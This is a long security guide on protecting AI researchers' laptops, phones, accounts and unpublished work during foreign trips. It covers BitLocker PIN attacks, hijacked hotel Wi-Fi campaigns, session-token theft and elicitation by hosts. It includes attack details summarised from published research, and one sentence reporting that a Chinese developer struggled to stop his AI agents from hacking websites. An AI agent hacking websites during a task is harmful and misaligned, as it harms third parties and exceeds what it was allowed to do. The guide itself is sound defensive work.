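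How well encryption protects a laptop therefore depends on how the laptop gets its key when it starts. BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, relies on a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which may be a separate part or a function of the processor. By default, the chip releases the key automatically once it recognises the start-up software. This is convenient because the owner doesn't have to do anything, but it also means an intruder who has the whole laptop can unlock the drive by turning the laptop on. Only the Windows start-up software and the lock screen then protect the data, and researchers keep finding flaws in both.

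*A Decade of BitLocker Vulnerabilities* (Afonin, 2026) surveys these flaws for police investigators. Some can be exploited with only a USB stick in about five minutes, even on a fully updated laptop. On many business laptops sold between about 2016 and 2023, a specialist can also read the key as it travels from a separate security chip to the processor. In one demonstration on a Lenovo ThinkPad, this took 43 seconds once the equipment was in place. No software update can prevent it. Afonin writes for Elcomsoft, a company that sells forensic tools and has an interest in showing that encryption can be beaten. But he also explains what defeats each attack, and a start-up PIN defeats most of those on a switched-off laptop.

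A start-up PIN is a code that the traveller types before Windows loads, and the chip won't release the key without it. In May 2026 a researcher published a BitLocker bypass known as YellowKey. Microsoft's *Windows BitLocker Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) advised companies to consider temporary protections if staff took their devices home or on business trips, and confirmed that nobody could exploit the flaw on a laptop with a start-up PIN. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre gave the same assurance about the PIN. Microsoft patched the flaw in June.

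Werling, Prein and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin showed in *Hello Again* (November 2026) that the usual PIN is too short. Windows sets the security chip to allow 32 wrong guesses and then one more every ten minutes, so trying all one million six-digit PINs should take about 19 years. But many modern laptops store the count of wrong guesses on a memory chip on the motherboard. The researchers found ways to reset the count by restoring an old copy of that memory after each batch of guesses. On one laptop they managed about 34 guesses a minute, at which rate trying every PIN would take 20 days. They made only 236 guesses and calculated the rest, but nothing about the method suggests that it would slow down later.

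At that speed, the time an intruder has with the laptop matters a great deal:

| Time with the laptop | Guesses | Share of six-digit PINs | Share of eight-digit PINs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | about 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Two hours on each of five evenings | about 20,000 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Five days | about 246,000 | 25% | 0.25% |
| Three weeks | over 1 million | 100% | 1% |

These figures overstate what a hotel-room intruder could do, because they leave out the time he needs to open the laptop and attach his equipment. Even without that delay, a random six-digit PIN should keep him out for an evening. It gives much less protection if a thief keeps the laptop or officials hold it. US border officers can normally detain a device for up to five days, and in that time someone using this method would have a one in four chance of finding the PIN. The table also assumes that the PIN is random.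 If the traveller chose a date from the past hundred years, there are only about 36,500 possibilities, and the equipment would try them all in 18 hours.

The weakness affects many AMD laptops and Intel laptops with certain memory chips from Winbond, a large manufacturer, and buyers usually can't tell which chip a laptop contains. None of the manufacturers had committed to fixing the underlying flaws when Werling and colleagues published. Adding two digits to the PIN raises the longest time an attacker would need to guess it to about six years. TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* explains that Windows accepts start-up PINs of up to 20 digits and that administrators can allow letters and symbols, so companies can make PINs even harder to guess.

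Even an eight-digit PIN is too short on two older generations of AMD processors. According to Afonin, specialists can extract the chip's secret and then guess the PIN on fast hardware within hours, with no limit on attempts. A company choosing laptops for travel can avoid those processors or require a long passphrase.

The PIN also makes some work for the IT department. Eclypsium, a security company, points out that a laptop with a start-up PIN can't restart by itself to install updates, because somebody has to type the code. It also expects many calls from people who have forgotten their PINs. This may be a real burden for a whole workforce, but it seems minor for the few dozen laptops that go to high-risk places.

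Staff can easily confuse the start-up PIN with the Windows Hello PIN, which unlocks the screen after Windows has loaded. A laptop with a Hello PIN can still unlock its drive for anyone who switches it on. The Berlin researchers' method would also find a four-digit Hello PIN within 40 hours. In some companies that PIN gives access to company accounts through single sign-on, so the intruder would get into those accounts as well as the files on the laptop.

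### Why a locked laptop is weaker than one that is off

A start-up PIN does not protect a laptop that is already running or asleep. The encryption key stays in the laptop's memory in both states, so an intruder only has to get past the lock screen or read the memory.

On 19 November 2026 Abdelhamid Naceri, who had also published YellowKey, described a way past the Windows 11 lock screen. According to Cybernews' *Disgruntled researcher cooks again*, he got into a fully updated laptop with BitLocker five minutes after finding the flaw. An engineer at the security company ThreatLocker reproduced the method and copied a file onto a locked test machine. Both got in through a restricted system account, so it is less clear how much of the owner's data an intruder could reach, although Cybernews considers a full takeover possible. The method works only if at least one account on the laptop is linked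 to an online Microsoft account. Microsoft was working on a fix but had not released one by 24 November, according to Infobae's *Fallo de Windows 11 permite saltar la pantalla de bloqueo* (2026).

ThreatLocker recommended a start-up PIN, which helps only if the laptop is off or hibernating. In hibernation, Windows saves the contents of memory to the encrypted drive and cuts the power. Closing the lid usually puts a laptop to sleep, which leaves the encryption key in memory.

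Shutting a laptop down and using a start-up PIN therefore depend on each other. Without a PIN, shutting down achieves little, because an intruder can switch the laptop on again and the drive will unlock. If the laptop has a PIN but is only asleep, the intruder doesn't need the PIN, because the owner already entered it at start-up. Many travellers take only one of these precautions and presumably believe they are safe.

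Ports are a risk mainly while a laptop is running. Some connectors, such as Thunderbolt, can give an attached device direct access to memory, which holds the key. Kernel DMA Protection in Windows can block this, but laptops made before 2019 generally lack it and some newer ones have it turned off. Afonin adds that manufacturers sometimes protect the external ports but overlook slots inside the case. A company should turn the protection on. It can also stop Windows from automatically opening USB drives, one of the precautions Infobae lists against the November flaw.

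During some large Windows updates, BitLocker temporarily stores an unprotected key on the drive so that the laptop can restart without help. Anyone who takes the laptop before it has restarted properly can read everything on it. Staff should finish updates before they leave home, because an update that stalls in a hotel room may leave the drive unprotected all evening.

### Phones before and after the first unlock

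A modern phone encrypts its contents with keys that depend on both the passcode and a secret inside the phone. When the phone is switched on, it is in the "before first unlock" state, and most of those keys are unavailable until someone enters the passcode. The phone then enters the "after first unlock" state, in which many keys stay in memory even when the screen is locked, so that the phone can show who is calling or download messages.

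Someone who wants data from a phone before its first unlock generally has to find the passcode. Werling and colleagues explain that Apple, Google and Samsung make this hard with dedicated hardware that imposes longer and longer waits after wrong guesses. Some phones also lock permanently or erase themselves. After the first unlock, extraction equipment may not need the passcode if its maker knows of a flaw in the phone's software. Equipment makers keep these flaws secret and phone makers keep fixing them, so a company can't know which phones the equipment can open on a given day. Turning a phone off returns it to the more secure state it was in before the first unlock.

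Recent phones return to that state by restarting automatically after about three days without an unlock. Apple introduced this for iPhones in 2024, and Google followed for Android in 2025. The restart helps when somebody has taken the phone and has to wait for equipment or a specialist. It doesn't protect a phone left in the room during a two-hour dinner, so the traveller has to switch it off herself.

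In the Xu case, investigators extracted data from the spies' own phones. Police took four phones from Xu and the colleague arrested with him. Investigators got information from three, including messages about attempts to obtain trade secrets. They got nothing from the fourth because someone erased it remotely soon after the arrest. A company can't safely do this to a phone that officials are holding, but it can erase a stolen phone that is still connected to a network. A careful thief will keep the phone offline to prevent this.

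### Police phone tools in China

Lookout (2025), a company that sells phone security, analysed an Android app called Massistant that police in China use to collect data from phones. An officer installs the app by hand and connects the phone to a computer that runs companion software. The app then collects text messages, images, audio, contacts and location data, and can collect messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Massistant's apparent maker, Meiya Pico, has about 40% of the mainland Chinese market for digital forensics. It has also trained police from other countries, so travellers may encounter similar methods outside China.

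Massistant requests a series of permissions on the phone's screen and can approve some of them automatically. This suggests that officers use it on phones that are already unlocked, whether with a passcode from the owner or by some other means. Encryption and device state would not help at that point. Blocking the USB port wouldn't be a complete defence either, since the newest version Lookout examined can also connect over Wi-Fi. The owner's employer is still protected if the phone contains nothing important.

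The app is designed to remove itself when the officer unplugs the phone. Lookout presumes that this sometimes fails, because users of Chinese forums have asked how to get rid of an app they found after police returned their phones. Schneier's *New Mobile Phone Forensics Tool* quotes a news article reporting that Kristina Balaam, the Lookout researcher who wrote the analysis, considers it good news that the app leaves evidence behind. That evidence helps a traveller who finds it, but finding none does not show that the phone was untouched, because the app may have removed itself as intended.

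Lookout's analysis is good evidence that Chinese police have a convenient way to copy an unlocked phone, but weak evidence of how often they use it on foreign engineers. The samples date from mid-2019 to early 2023, and the company has only anecdotal reports that police examine business travellers' phones. It also reports that researchers have found hidden surveillance software on some phones after police returned them, but gives no details of those cases. Massistant itself doesn't seem able to send data once the phone is away from the police computer.

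### Tampering that waits for the next login

Encryption stops an intruder from reading a laptop's drive, but it helps less if he tampers with the laptop and its owner then uses it. He might replace some of the software that runs before Windows, or hide a small recorder inside the case, to capture her PIN or password, whatever its length, when she next types it. He may have to return for the recording or the laptop, which is easy if she is staying for a week and the hotel is cooperating with him.

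The main defence against altered software is verified boot, a start-up check that lets a device run only system software signed by its maker or owner. The security chip also withholds the drive's key if the start-up software has changed, and BitLocker then prompts for a long recovery key. A traveller who unexpectedly sees this prompt abroad should call her company before she types anything, because she can't tell from the screen whether the cause is tampering or a harmless firmware update.

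For years, verified boot on Windows laptops has accepted old start-up software with a valid signature, even versions with known flaws. An intruder can therefore reintroduce a flaw that Microsoft has already patched. The remedy is to make laptops reject the 2011 certificate behind those old signatures, but Afonin reported in May 2026 that Microsoft had not yet enforced this widely. A company that manages its own laptops can make the change itself before a trip. It should also set a firmware password, which stops an intruder from changing the start-up settings, although Eclypsium notes that a password would not have stopped YellowKey.

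Criminals as well as states use this route. Since at least October 2022, sellers on hacking forums have offered BlackLotus, a program that runs before Windows starts and can turn off BitLocker.

Verified boot checks only system software. It doesn't detect a recorder wired to the keyboard or block an ordinary app such as Massistant, which an officer installs much as the owner would install any other app. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped the malware on the French employee's computer either, since malware can run inside Windows after a normal start. No check on the laptop can rule out every kind of tampering, so a company worried about the researcher's next login has to limit what that login can reach.

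### Seals, carrying the device and switching it off

A tamper seal is a sticker or coating over a laptop's screws that shows damage if someone opens the case. Some travellers paint the screws with glitter nail polish and photograph the pattern, which is hard to reproduce. A seal doesn't prevent tampering, and it can reveal only an intrusion that involves opening the case, not one where someone starts the laptop from a USB stick. An intruder who expects a standard sticker may also bring a replacement.

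Seals work only if the traveller checks them. Every time she returns to her room, even late at night, she has to compare the seals on the screws with her photograph before she logs in. If the pattern looks slightly different, then without a rule to follow she will probably convince herself that her bag scratched it rather than stop working in the middle of a conference. The company should therefore tell her before the trip that if she has any doubt, she should not log in and should call the office.

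Carrying the devices everywhere protects them better, because an intruder never gets time alone with them. But it is tiring, and an ordinary thief can take a laptop more easily from a restaurant than from a hotel room. Hosts can also ask visitors to leave their devices outside a meeting room. There seem to be no good published figures on how often travellers leave behind a laptop they meant to keep with them. If a researcher on a five-day trip has three occasions a day when taking it along is a nuisance, such as breakfast, the gym and dinner, and she takes it 95% of the time, the chance that she leaves it at least once is 54%. The Xu case suggests that 95% may be optimistic, since his guests left their computers in their rooms when they went to dinner.

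Switching devices off takes a few seconds and needs no judgement, so people are more likely to keep doing it than to inspect screws every day. With a long start-up PIN on the laptop and a strong passcode on the phone, it protects the stored data well for an evening. It doesn't stop someone from stealing a device or hiding hardware in it. Travellers will also sometimes forget, so companies can set laptops to hibernate after a short time or when the lid closes, which covers many of those lapses.

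An examination after the trip will rarely settle whether someone tampered with a device. An intruder who only copied the drive may have changed nothing on it, Massistant is built to delete itself, and Xu ordered the destruction of his own malware. If a company thinks there is a 5% chance that someone tampered with a laptop, and its examination would detect tampering one time in five, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 4%. These figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any examination that misses most tampering. A company should therefore decide what to do with returned devices based more on where they have been and how long they were out of the traveller's sight than on whether an examination found something.

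## Hotel networks, mobile networks and remote access to company accounts

An intruder who controls the network a researcher uses can steal her login without entering her hotel room. He may have hacked the hotel's Wi-Fi from another country, or work for a state that can give orders to the local internet provider.

### From the hotel room to the company's login page

Suppose the researcher opens her laptop to read her work email. The laptop joins the hotel's Wi-Fi, and Windows sends a short unencrypted request to a Microsoft address to check whether it has internet access. The hotel's gateway, which connects guests to the internet, responds with a login page called a captive portal. Guests often log in with a surname and room number, which lets the hotel, or the contractor that runs its Wi-Fi, identify whose laptop it is.

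Her browser then looks up the numerical address of the company's login page in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Hotel gateways often answer these lookups too. Hackers who took over several gateways in 2026 could therefore forge the answers and send guests to their own servers (The Hacker News, 2026).

Before the browser shows the login page, it checks the server's certificate to confirm that the server belongs to the domain in the address bar. If someone has redirected her to a false server, this check normally fails and the browser warns her. If the check succeeds, she enters her password and second factor, and the company's login system sends back a session token. The browser stores the token and sends it with each later request, so she may not have to log in again for weeks.

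If a staff member's second factor is a code sent by text message, the mobile operator can read it. The University of Exeter suggests switching to an app or a hardware key before a trip, mainly because texts may not arrive abroad. Switching also keeps the code away from the operator.

| Who | Sees during an ordinary encrypted login | Can alter | Still sees if all traffic uses a VPN |
|---|---|---|---|
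| Hotel or its Wi-Fi contractor | Guest's name and room, most site names, times and amounts of data | Portal page, DNS answers, unencrypted traffic | Name and room, the VPN's address, times and amounts |
| Internet provider | The hotel's address, most site names, times and amounts | DNS answers, unencrypted traffic | The VPN's address, times and amounts |
| Mobile operator | Phone's location, numbers called and texted, contents of ordinary calls and texts | Text messages, unencrypted data | Location, calls and texts, the VPN's address |

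All three can also block a connection. A state that can compel them to cooperate can combine what they know.

A roaming phone usually sends its data through its home operator before it reaches the internet, so visitors to China can often open sites that the hotel Wi-Fi blocks. But the local operator still carries the traffic and knows roughly where the phone is. If a researcher and a local engineer spend the evening in the same restaurant with their phones on, their operators' records may show it, even if neither makes a call. Exeter advises staff in high-risk countries to consider keeping devices off or in aeroplane mode when they don't need them.

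### What web encryption and a VPN leave exposed

Ordinary web encryption hides a traveler's password, session token and email contents from the hotel and the internet provider. It usually doesn't hide the names of the sites she visits, and a visit to an AI company's login page suggests where she works.

A certificate also shows only that she has reached the domain in the address bar, not that its owner is honest. In March 2025 Google found a campaign against diplomats in Southeast Asia and other targets by UNC6384, a hacking group it links to China. *Deception in Depth* (Whitsell, 2025) describes how, when a browser checked for a captive portal, the hackers redirected it to a page that offered malware disguised as a missing Adobe plugin. The page had a valid certificate, so the browser gave no warning. About two dozen victims downloaded the malware, according to *China-Linked Hackers Targeted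 Diplomats in Asia, Google Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts the laptop's traffic and sends it to a server the company trusts, which passes it on to the internet. If all traffic goes through the VPN, the hotel can't see which sites she visits or forge DNS answers. To save capacity, many companies send only the traffic for their internal systems through the VPN, so a login to a cloud service such as Microsoft 365 may still depend on the hotel's gateway. ReliaQuest, the security company that first reported the 2026 hotel attacks, says that routing all traffic, including DNS lookups, through the corporate network effectively stops them.

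On most hotel networks, a VPN can't connect until the guest has got past the captive portal. For that minute or so, the laptop follows whatever redirects the gateway sends. The guest expects an unfamiliar page to ask her for something, so a fake update prompt is much more convincing than it would be in the office. If she accepts the update and it installs malware, the VPN won't protect her, because the malware runs on the laptop and can read data before the VPN encrypts it.

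### DarkHotel

The best-known past hacking campaign against hotel guests is DarkHotel, which the Russian security company Kaspersky made public in November 2014. Its targets included chief executives, sales and marketing directors, and senior research staff from the United States and Asia who were doing business in the Asia-Pacific region. According to Kaspersky (2014), the hackers were already inside the hotel's network and waited for a guest to log in with a surname and room number. They then offered the guest an update for familiar software, such as Adobe Flash or Google Toolbar. The update installed a backdoor that let them add tools to record keystrokes and collect stored passwords. Afterwards they deleted their tools from the hotel's network.

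Most of the Darkhotel group's hotel activity took place between August 2010 and 2013, according to Kaspersky's *The Darkhotel APT*. Kaspersky counted thousands of infections since 2008, but that figure greatly overstates the number of hotel victims because the group also spread malware indiscriminately through file-sharing networks. Kaspersky's researchers took decoy computers to the places where attacks had happened but drew no attacks. An employer therefore learns little by sending a test laptop to a hotel before its employee arrives.

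Other groups used hotels in the same period. Google's *APT28 Targets Hospitality Sector, Presents Threat to Travelers* mentions that investigators found the espionage program Duqu 2.0 on the networks of European hotels where participants in the Iranian nuclear negotiations stayed.

### Secret Blizzard in Moscow

Guests could have avoided the hotel Wi-Fi used in the DarkHotel attacks. Microsoft (2025) reported a campaign against foreign embassies in Moscow that intercepted traffic at the internet provider, so changing hotels would not have helped. Microsoft observed the campaign in February 2025 and believes it had been running since at least 2024. The US government attributes the group responsible, which Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard, to Russia's FSB.

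When a target's computer checked for internet access, the hackers put it behind a captive portal and redirected it to their own site. The site probably displayed a certificate error and prompted the user to download a fix, which was disguised as an installer for Kaspersky's antivirus software. The program installed new root certificates, which a computer uses to verify other certificates, so the computer then accepted the hackers' servers as genuine. Microsoft believes this let them read most of the target's web browsing, including some passwords and tokens. The program also created an administrator account with a fixed password so the hackers could return.

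Microsoft had earlier assessed with only low confidence that this group spied on targets inside Russia, but it now says it can confirm that the group is able to operate at the internet provider level. It is less sure about the role of SORM, Russia's system for monitoring communications, which it thinks "may be integral" to the operation. Microsoft doesn't say how many embassies the hackers got into. The method doesn't depend on the victim's profession, so it could also be used against AI researchers. If the FSB can redirect an embassy's traffic, it can presumably redirect a hotel guest's.

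Even with control of the provider, the hackers needed somebody to run their program and approve the Windows prompt. Companies can guard against this by taking administrator rights away from travellers and letting laptops run only approved software. Microsoft recommends both restrictions, as well as sending all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a trusted network. It also suggests using a provider, such as a satellite service, whose infrastructure the host country doesn't control.

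### Hijacked hotel Wi-Fi in 2026

Since early May 2026, hackers have been redirecting guests on hotel and conference networks in several countries. Microsoft (2026) named the campaign CaptiveCrunch and attributed it to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. ReliaQuest saw similarities to a different group, which is linked to Russian military intelligence, but it makes no difference to a hotel guest which group is responsible.

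Some guests get a fake Microsoft 365 login page, and others get a fake browser or Windows update. The fake updates install malware that copies passwords and session tokens and can record keystrokes, webcam images and sound. Since 16 July some guests have also encountered device code phishing, which abuses a login method meant for devices without a browser. The hacker starts a login on his own computer, receives a short code, and persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's real login page. When she completes the login, including the second factor, his computer is signed in to her account.

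ReliaQuest found hijacked gateways in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia. According to iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch*, the affected travellers worked in finance, law, health care, energy and other fields, so the hackers don't seem to have singled out AI companies. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, but didn't say whether any of their staff were victims.

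The hackers probably got in through contractors that manage Wi-Fi for many hotels at once. Cybernews' *Russian hackers found in hotel chain WiFis, targeting travelers* reports that researchers at Black Lotus Labs believe three such companies, which serve seven of the ten largest American hotel chains, were likely victims. The researchers identified at least 70 compromised networks, a small number compared with the thousands of hotels the chains operate, though the hackers could presumably add more while they have access to the contractors. About a dozen of the networks' addresses were around Las Vegas in the weeks before Black Hat and DEF CON, two large security conferences. A big machine-learning conference would also bring many useful targets to the same hotels.

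An employer that takes precautions only for trips to Russia or China would have missed all of this. Renting a flat instead of staying in a hotel may not help much. Microsoft found that another Russian group had been hijacking DNS lookups through vulnerable home and small-office routers since at least August 2025.

Microsoft recommends using mobile data, which avoids the hotel's gateway and captive portal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Midnight Blizzard Targets Travelers via Captive Portals*. This works well in Las Vegas but less well in Moscow, where the Russian state can also reach the mobile operators. Microsoft also advises employers to review what information staff give hotels when they join the Wi-Fi, Help Net Security's *Russian hackers abuse hotel Wi-Fi networks to steal Microsoft 365 credentials* (2026) reports. A researcher could, for example, use a personal email address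 rather than a work address that names her employer.

### Why a session token can matter more than files

Suppose the researcher has followed all the advice about stored data, so her laptop holds only a slide deck, but she has logged in to her company email in the browser. An intruder who copies her files gets slides that she will show in public the next day. If he copies the session token, he may be able to use his own computer to open her mailbox, her team's chat and any documents her account can access.

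An attacker who has taken over a traveller's account can use it to gain further access, for example by asking a colleague for it in her name. Microsoft (2026) described how an attacker it calls Storm-2949 used a compromised identity to breach a whole cloud environment. Jisc, which runs the British universities' network, tells institutions in *Cyber-secure international travel* to assume that someone will try to get into travellers' devices "and the systems they provide access to".

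Passkeys are login credentials tied to the real site's domain, so they don't work on fake login pages. But they don't stop device code phishing, where the victim logs in on the real page, or malware that copies the session token after login. Microsoft recommends that companies block device code logins for staff who don't need them. Most researchers who work on a laptop don't need them.

### Limiting what a traveller's login can reach

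No precaution against theft is complete, so a company also has to limit what a thief could do with a stolen login. It can do this with conditional access rules, which allow or refuse a sign-in based on the device, location and user.

It is safer to remove a traveller's access to code repositories and training clusters for the dates of the trip than to refuse logins from listed countries. Blocking by country stops her from opening these systems in a Moscow hotel out of habit, and it stops a careless intruder who works from there, but a careful intruder will get around it by renting a server in California. The block can also miss the traveller herself, because login systems generally infer location from the internet address, and she may appear to be at home if she uses the company's VPN or a roaming SIM card. Removing the access from her account restricts her login wherever it seems to come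 from.

Short sessions limit how long a stolen token works. If travellers must log in every eight hours instead of every thirty days, an intruder can't use one stolen token to read a researcher's email for a month. But eight hours is enough time to steal model weights, since an intruder with a fast link could copy a file the size of Mistral Large 4 in 14 minutes. If the intruder's malware is still on the laptop, it can also capture a new token at each login. Short sessions help protect email, but they don't make it safe for a traveller's account to keep access to weights.

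A company can also accept logins only from laptops it has registered, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Midnight Blizzard has got around such rules by using stolen logins to register its own devices, so the company should block new registrations on a traveller's account while she is away. Some systems can tie a token to one laptop's security chip so that a stolen copy won't work on another machine, but not every application supports this.

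Browser-only access leaves much less on a laptop's drive than a mail program does, particularly if the company blocks downloads. But the browser still holds a session token, and one of the CaptiveCrunch programs was written mainly to steal those. Browser-only access therefore protects best against someone who copies the drive, and rather poorly against malware on a running laptop. Exeter tells staff that in high-risk countries they may have to use web versions of its services instead of installed programs, and its loan laptops may come with that restriction.

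The most thorough measure is a temporary account. The researcher's normal account stays locked while she travels, and she gets a new one with her calendar, her slides and an address to which a few colleagues can forward messages. It has no access to code, weights or the team's chat history. Someone who steals its token can see her travel arrangements and any messages her colleagues have forwarded, including any sensitive ones. The company deletes the account when she returns. She can do little of her normal work with it, which may be acceptable for a five-day conference but probably isn't for a two-month stay.

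### When the rules fail during the trip

These protections depend heavily on the VPN, but some of the countries where a traveller most needs one restrict its use. China allows only state-approved providers to offer cross-border VPN services, though companies can lease approved international lines. Russia and Iran also restrict VPNs. There seem to be few public cases of visitors getting into trouble for using an employer's VPN, but a company shouldn't rely on that when the state may already be interested in the traveller. It should consult a local lawyer before the trip.

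A legal VPN may not work either, because China's filters slow down or block connections that look like VPN traffic. If the company sets the laptop to refuse all traffic without the VPN, the researcher is cut off. If the laptop falls back to the ordinary connection instead, she loses the VPN's protection where the network is most hostile, perhaps without noticing. Being cut off is better for someone with access to valuable secrets, but only if she has another way to reach the company, such as a roaming phone tested beforehand.

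Exeter warns that services such as Gmail may be blocked, so staff at a company that runs its email on Google's servers may be unable to read it on hotel Wi-Fi. A researcher who can't read her email and needs to send a revised slide to her co-author in the next half-hour will probably use whatever works, which may be her personal email or a local messaging app. The company's rules don't apply to those accounts, and it can't cancel their sessions. A single attachment sent this way could expose more material than a week of browser-only access was meant to protect.

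A deadline can also lead staff at home to give a traveller too much access. Suppose a training run fails while the only person who understands its configuration is in a Shanghai hotel. The engineer on call can restore her full access in two minutes, and refusing may waste a day on thousands of chips. He will be tempted to agree, and may forget to remove the access afterwards. Often a colleague at home can make the repair while she advises over an encrypted call, though someone may be listening to what she says in her room. If she needs access herself, the engineer should limit it to the system she has to repair, exclude the raw weights, and set the access to expire automatically after an hour or two.

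## Approaches and pressure during a trip

Even if a company locks a researcher's accounts and lends her an empty laptop, someone she meets on the trip can still try to get a training recipe by asking her about it, which may be easier than breaking into a device or account. Conferences and research placements give a hostile state an easy way to reach a researcher, according to the University of Cambridge's *Travel and conferences*.

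Most of these approaches are friendly, and she can turn them down at any point. Coercion calls for different preparation because officials can keep her in a room or in the country.

### From the invitation to the follow-up message

An approach may begin with an invitation to give a talk, with flights, a hotel and a fee, as it did for the aviation engineers whom Xu Yanjun's ministry brought to China. Genuine organisers pay speakers too, so the money alone is weak evidence of an approach. A staff member has more reason to worry if she can't verify the organiser's link to the institution he names, if the fee is far above the usual rate, or if he prefers that she not mention the invitation at work. She can check the invitation by writing to the institution at an address she has found herself, and she should tell her employer before she accepts.

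CPNI's *Countries and Conferences* is the main British guidance on such trips, and NPSA, as CPNI is now called, still listed it in July 2026. It tells speakers to make sure that payment for attending doesn't create a conflict of interest or breach a contract. It is meant for academics, who often depend on a host's travel money. An AI company can afford to pay for its researcher's flights and hotel, so that she owes the host nothing and can leave early.

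CPNI also suggests questions to consider before accepting, including how sensitive the traveller's research is, whether the UK has imposed sanctions on the country, and whether people there could misunderstand what she is doing. It warns researchers not to assume that a foreign partner will handle legal compliance for both sides.

Visitors should read their invitation letters carefully. Under Chinese rules in force since 15 September 2026, whoever issues such a letter is responsible for its accuracy, and an organisation that provides a false one faces a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $7,000), according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). A visitor who makes false statements in her own visa application can be barred from entering China for one to five years. If a host describes a week of meetings at AI companies as tourism to save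 paperwork, the visitor should ask him to correct the letter.

Once a staff member has arrived, her host may control her schedule by booking the car, choosing the restaurant and filling her free afternoon with a visit she didn't ask for. Good hosts do this out of kindness, so she can't infer much from it, but it also lets the host decide who meets her alone and when her hotel room is empty. She should notice if her hosts keep separating her from her colleagues, or if a meeting changes at the last minute to include people nobody has introduced. It helps if she has booked her own hotel, travels with a colleague, and has agreed on times to check in with someone at home. CPNI asks managers to decide beforehand whom staff should report problems to and how often someone will ask staff whether they have concerns.

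A researcher's talk is usually the safest part of the visit, because she has prepared it and her employer can review the slides. Even so, the University of Manchester's *More government guidance on research security* reminds speakers that they may not know why everyone in the audience is there. The conversation afterwards is harder to handle. Someone who liked the talk may suggest a coffee and ask first about the published paper, then about what the team tried before it, and then about what it is trying now. He may also say something slightly wrong about her field and wait for her to correct him, which many researchers find hard to resist.

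A traveler can give away a lot without describing anything. If a competitor has narrowed down the method behind a model to eight possibilities, three honest answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough for him to identify it. "We tried that, it doesn't work" is such an answer, and it can sound like small talk. Her expression may also reveal the answer, even if she says nothing.

CPNI advises a traveller to be clear about which subjects she can and can't discuss, and to be "polite but firm if pressed to share more information". The University of Aberdeen's *Security When Working Overseas* recommends the simpler rule of keeping both talks and conversations with colleagues to what is already public. Someone from an AI company will find this easier than judging what is sensitive, provided that she knows what her company has published. She and her manager can go through the likely questions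 before she leaves and agree on a sentence such as "I can only talk about what's in the paper". She must use it even when the true answer would be harmless, because otherwise her refusals would show which subjects are sensitive.

Her new acquaintance may then ask for something small, such as the slides, a reading list, or a note on who works on what in her field. He may also offer to pay her for a short consulting report on trends in AI. None of this has to involve secrets. But if she accepts money without telling her employer, the next request becomes harder to refuse because he could reveal the first payment. Warning signs are a fee too large for the work and a wish to move the exchange to her private email. She can reply that her company handles all outside work and that he should write to her office address, which a genuine client will usually accept.

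Contact may continue after she gets home, as it did with the engineer in the Xu case. This stage is the hardest to judge, since keeping in touch is much of the reason people go to conferences. She should be suspicious if the conversation moves from their shared work to her employer's systems, or if the contact proposes meeting again in a third country with her expenses paid. A short conversation with the security team after each trip makes it easy for her to mention such contacts. The team can also notice if the same man has written to four of her colleagues, which none of them could see alone.

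Promising not to punish staff who report promptly helps here, as it does with border searches. A researcher who fears dismissal over a $500 fee will keep quiet, and her silence is more useful to the person who paid her than whatever she gave him for the money.

There is some evidence of approaches to visiting speakers. NPSA's *Implementation Scenario Videos* are training films based on real events at British universities, and the one that Manchester asks its researchers to watch deals with an overseas presentation and an approach by a government. The films don't indicate what share of an AI company's speakers will be approached.

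### Open exchange on a tour of Chinese AI labs

No device policy covers conversations about technical work, which are often the reason for the trip. These conversations can be ordinary and useful. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* gives a first-hand account of a 2026 tour in which a group of British and American AI specialists and writers spent nine days at companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

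The technicians the visitors met were eager to exchange technical knowledge. Some meetings took place in formal conference rooms, others over pizza or fried fish. Technicians said they built their models with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, even though Anthropic's service is blocked in China. A developer who trained his company's agents said the main difficulty was stopping them from hacking websites. In a late-night conversation, the author heard that China's internet regulator was leaving AI companies fairly free for the time being. After the meetings, people took out their phones and followed the visitors on X.

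The hosts had their own aims, which the local press reported openly. The Beijing News presented the tour as proof to a group of international experts that China was capable of innovative breakthroughs. It quoted an anonymous source who said Chinese practical experience was ahead of the visitors', leaving aside top American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The source also called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad and hoped that companies like Apple and Walmart would adopt them.

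This was an open exchange in which both sides knew who the others were and the hosts wanted publicity. Nothing in the account suggests espionage by either side. The account is good evidence of what such a trip is like for the visitor, but weak evidence of how these companies normally work, since, as the author warns, their staff were doing their best to make a good impression.

A researcher from OpenAI or Anthropic on the same tour would have had the same pleasant conversations, but with much more to lose. By the anonymous source's comparison, it is her experience that the hosts could still learn from. The trip included many things that a travelling security officer would call warning signs, such as late-night talks, curious engineers and new contacts who wanted to stay in touch. As far as anyone knows, they were all innocent. If a company tells its staff to treat such things as hostile,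 it will get many false alarms, and staff may soon ignore the advice.

If companies banned these trips, they would lose what their researchers gain from them, and each side would understand less about how the other handles dangerous systems. For most trips, it is enough to agree beforehand on what to discuss. A few researchers know everything needed to reproduce an unreleased model, and the company may reasonably prefer to send a colleague who doesn't. Whoever goes should also expect local newspapers to report the visit.

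### Questioning, detention and exit bans

Officials can pressure a visitor in ways that look similar at first but leave her with very different options. Questioning may last an hour and end with an apology. In detention, she may not be able to call anyone. Under an exit ban, she keeps her phone and hotel room and can move around the country, but she can't go home.

If officers question a staff member, she can ask whether she is free to leave. As at a border, lying is more dangerous than declining to answer. If they arrest her, she can ask them to inform her consulate, a right that foreigners have under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. She shouldn't sign a statement she can't read.

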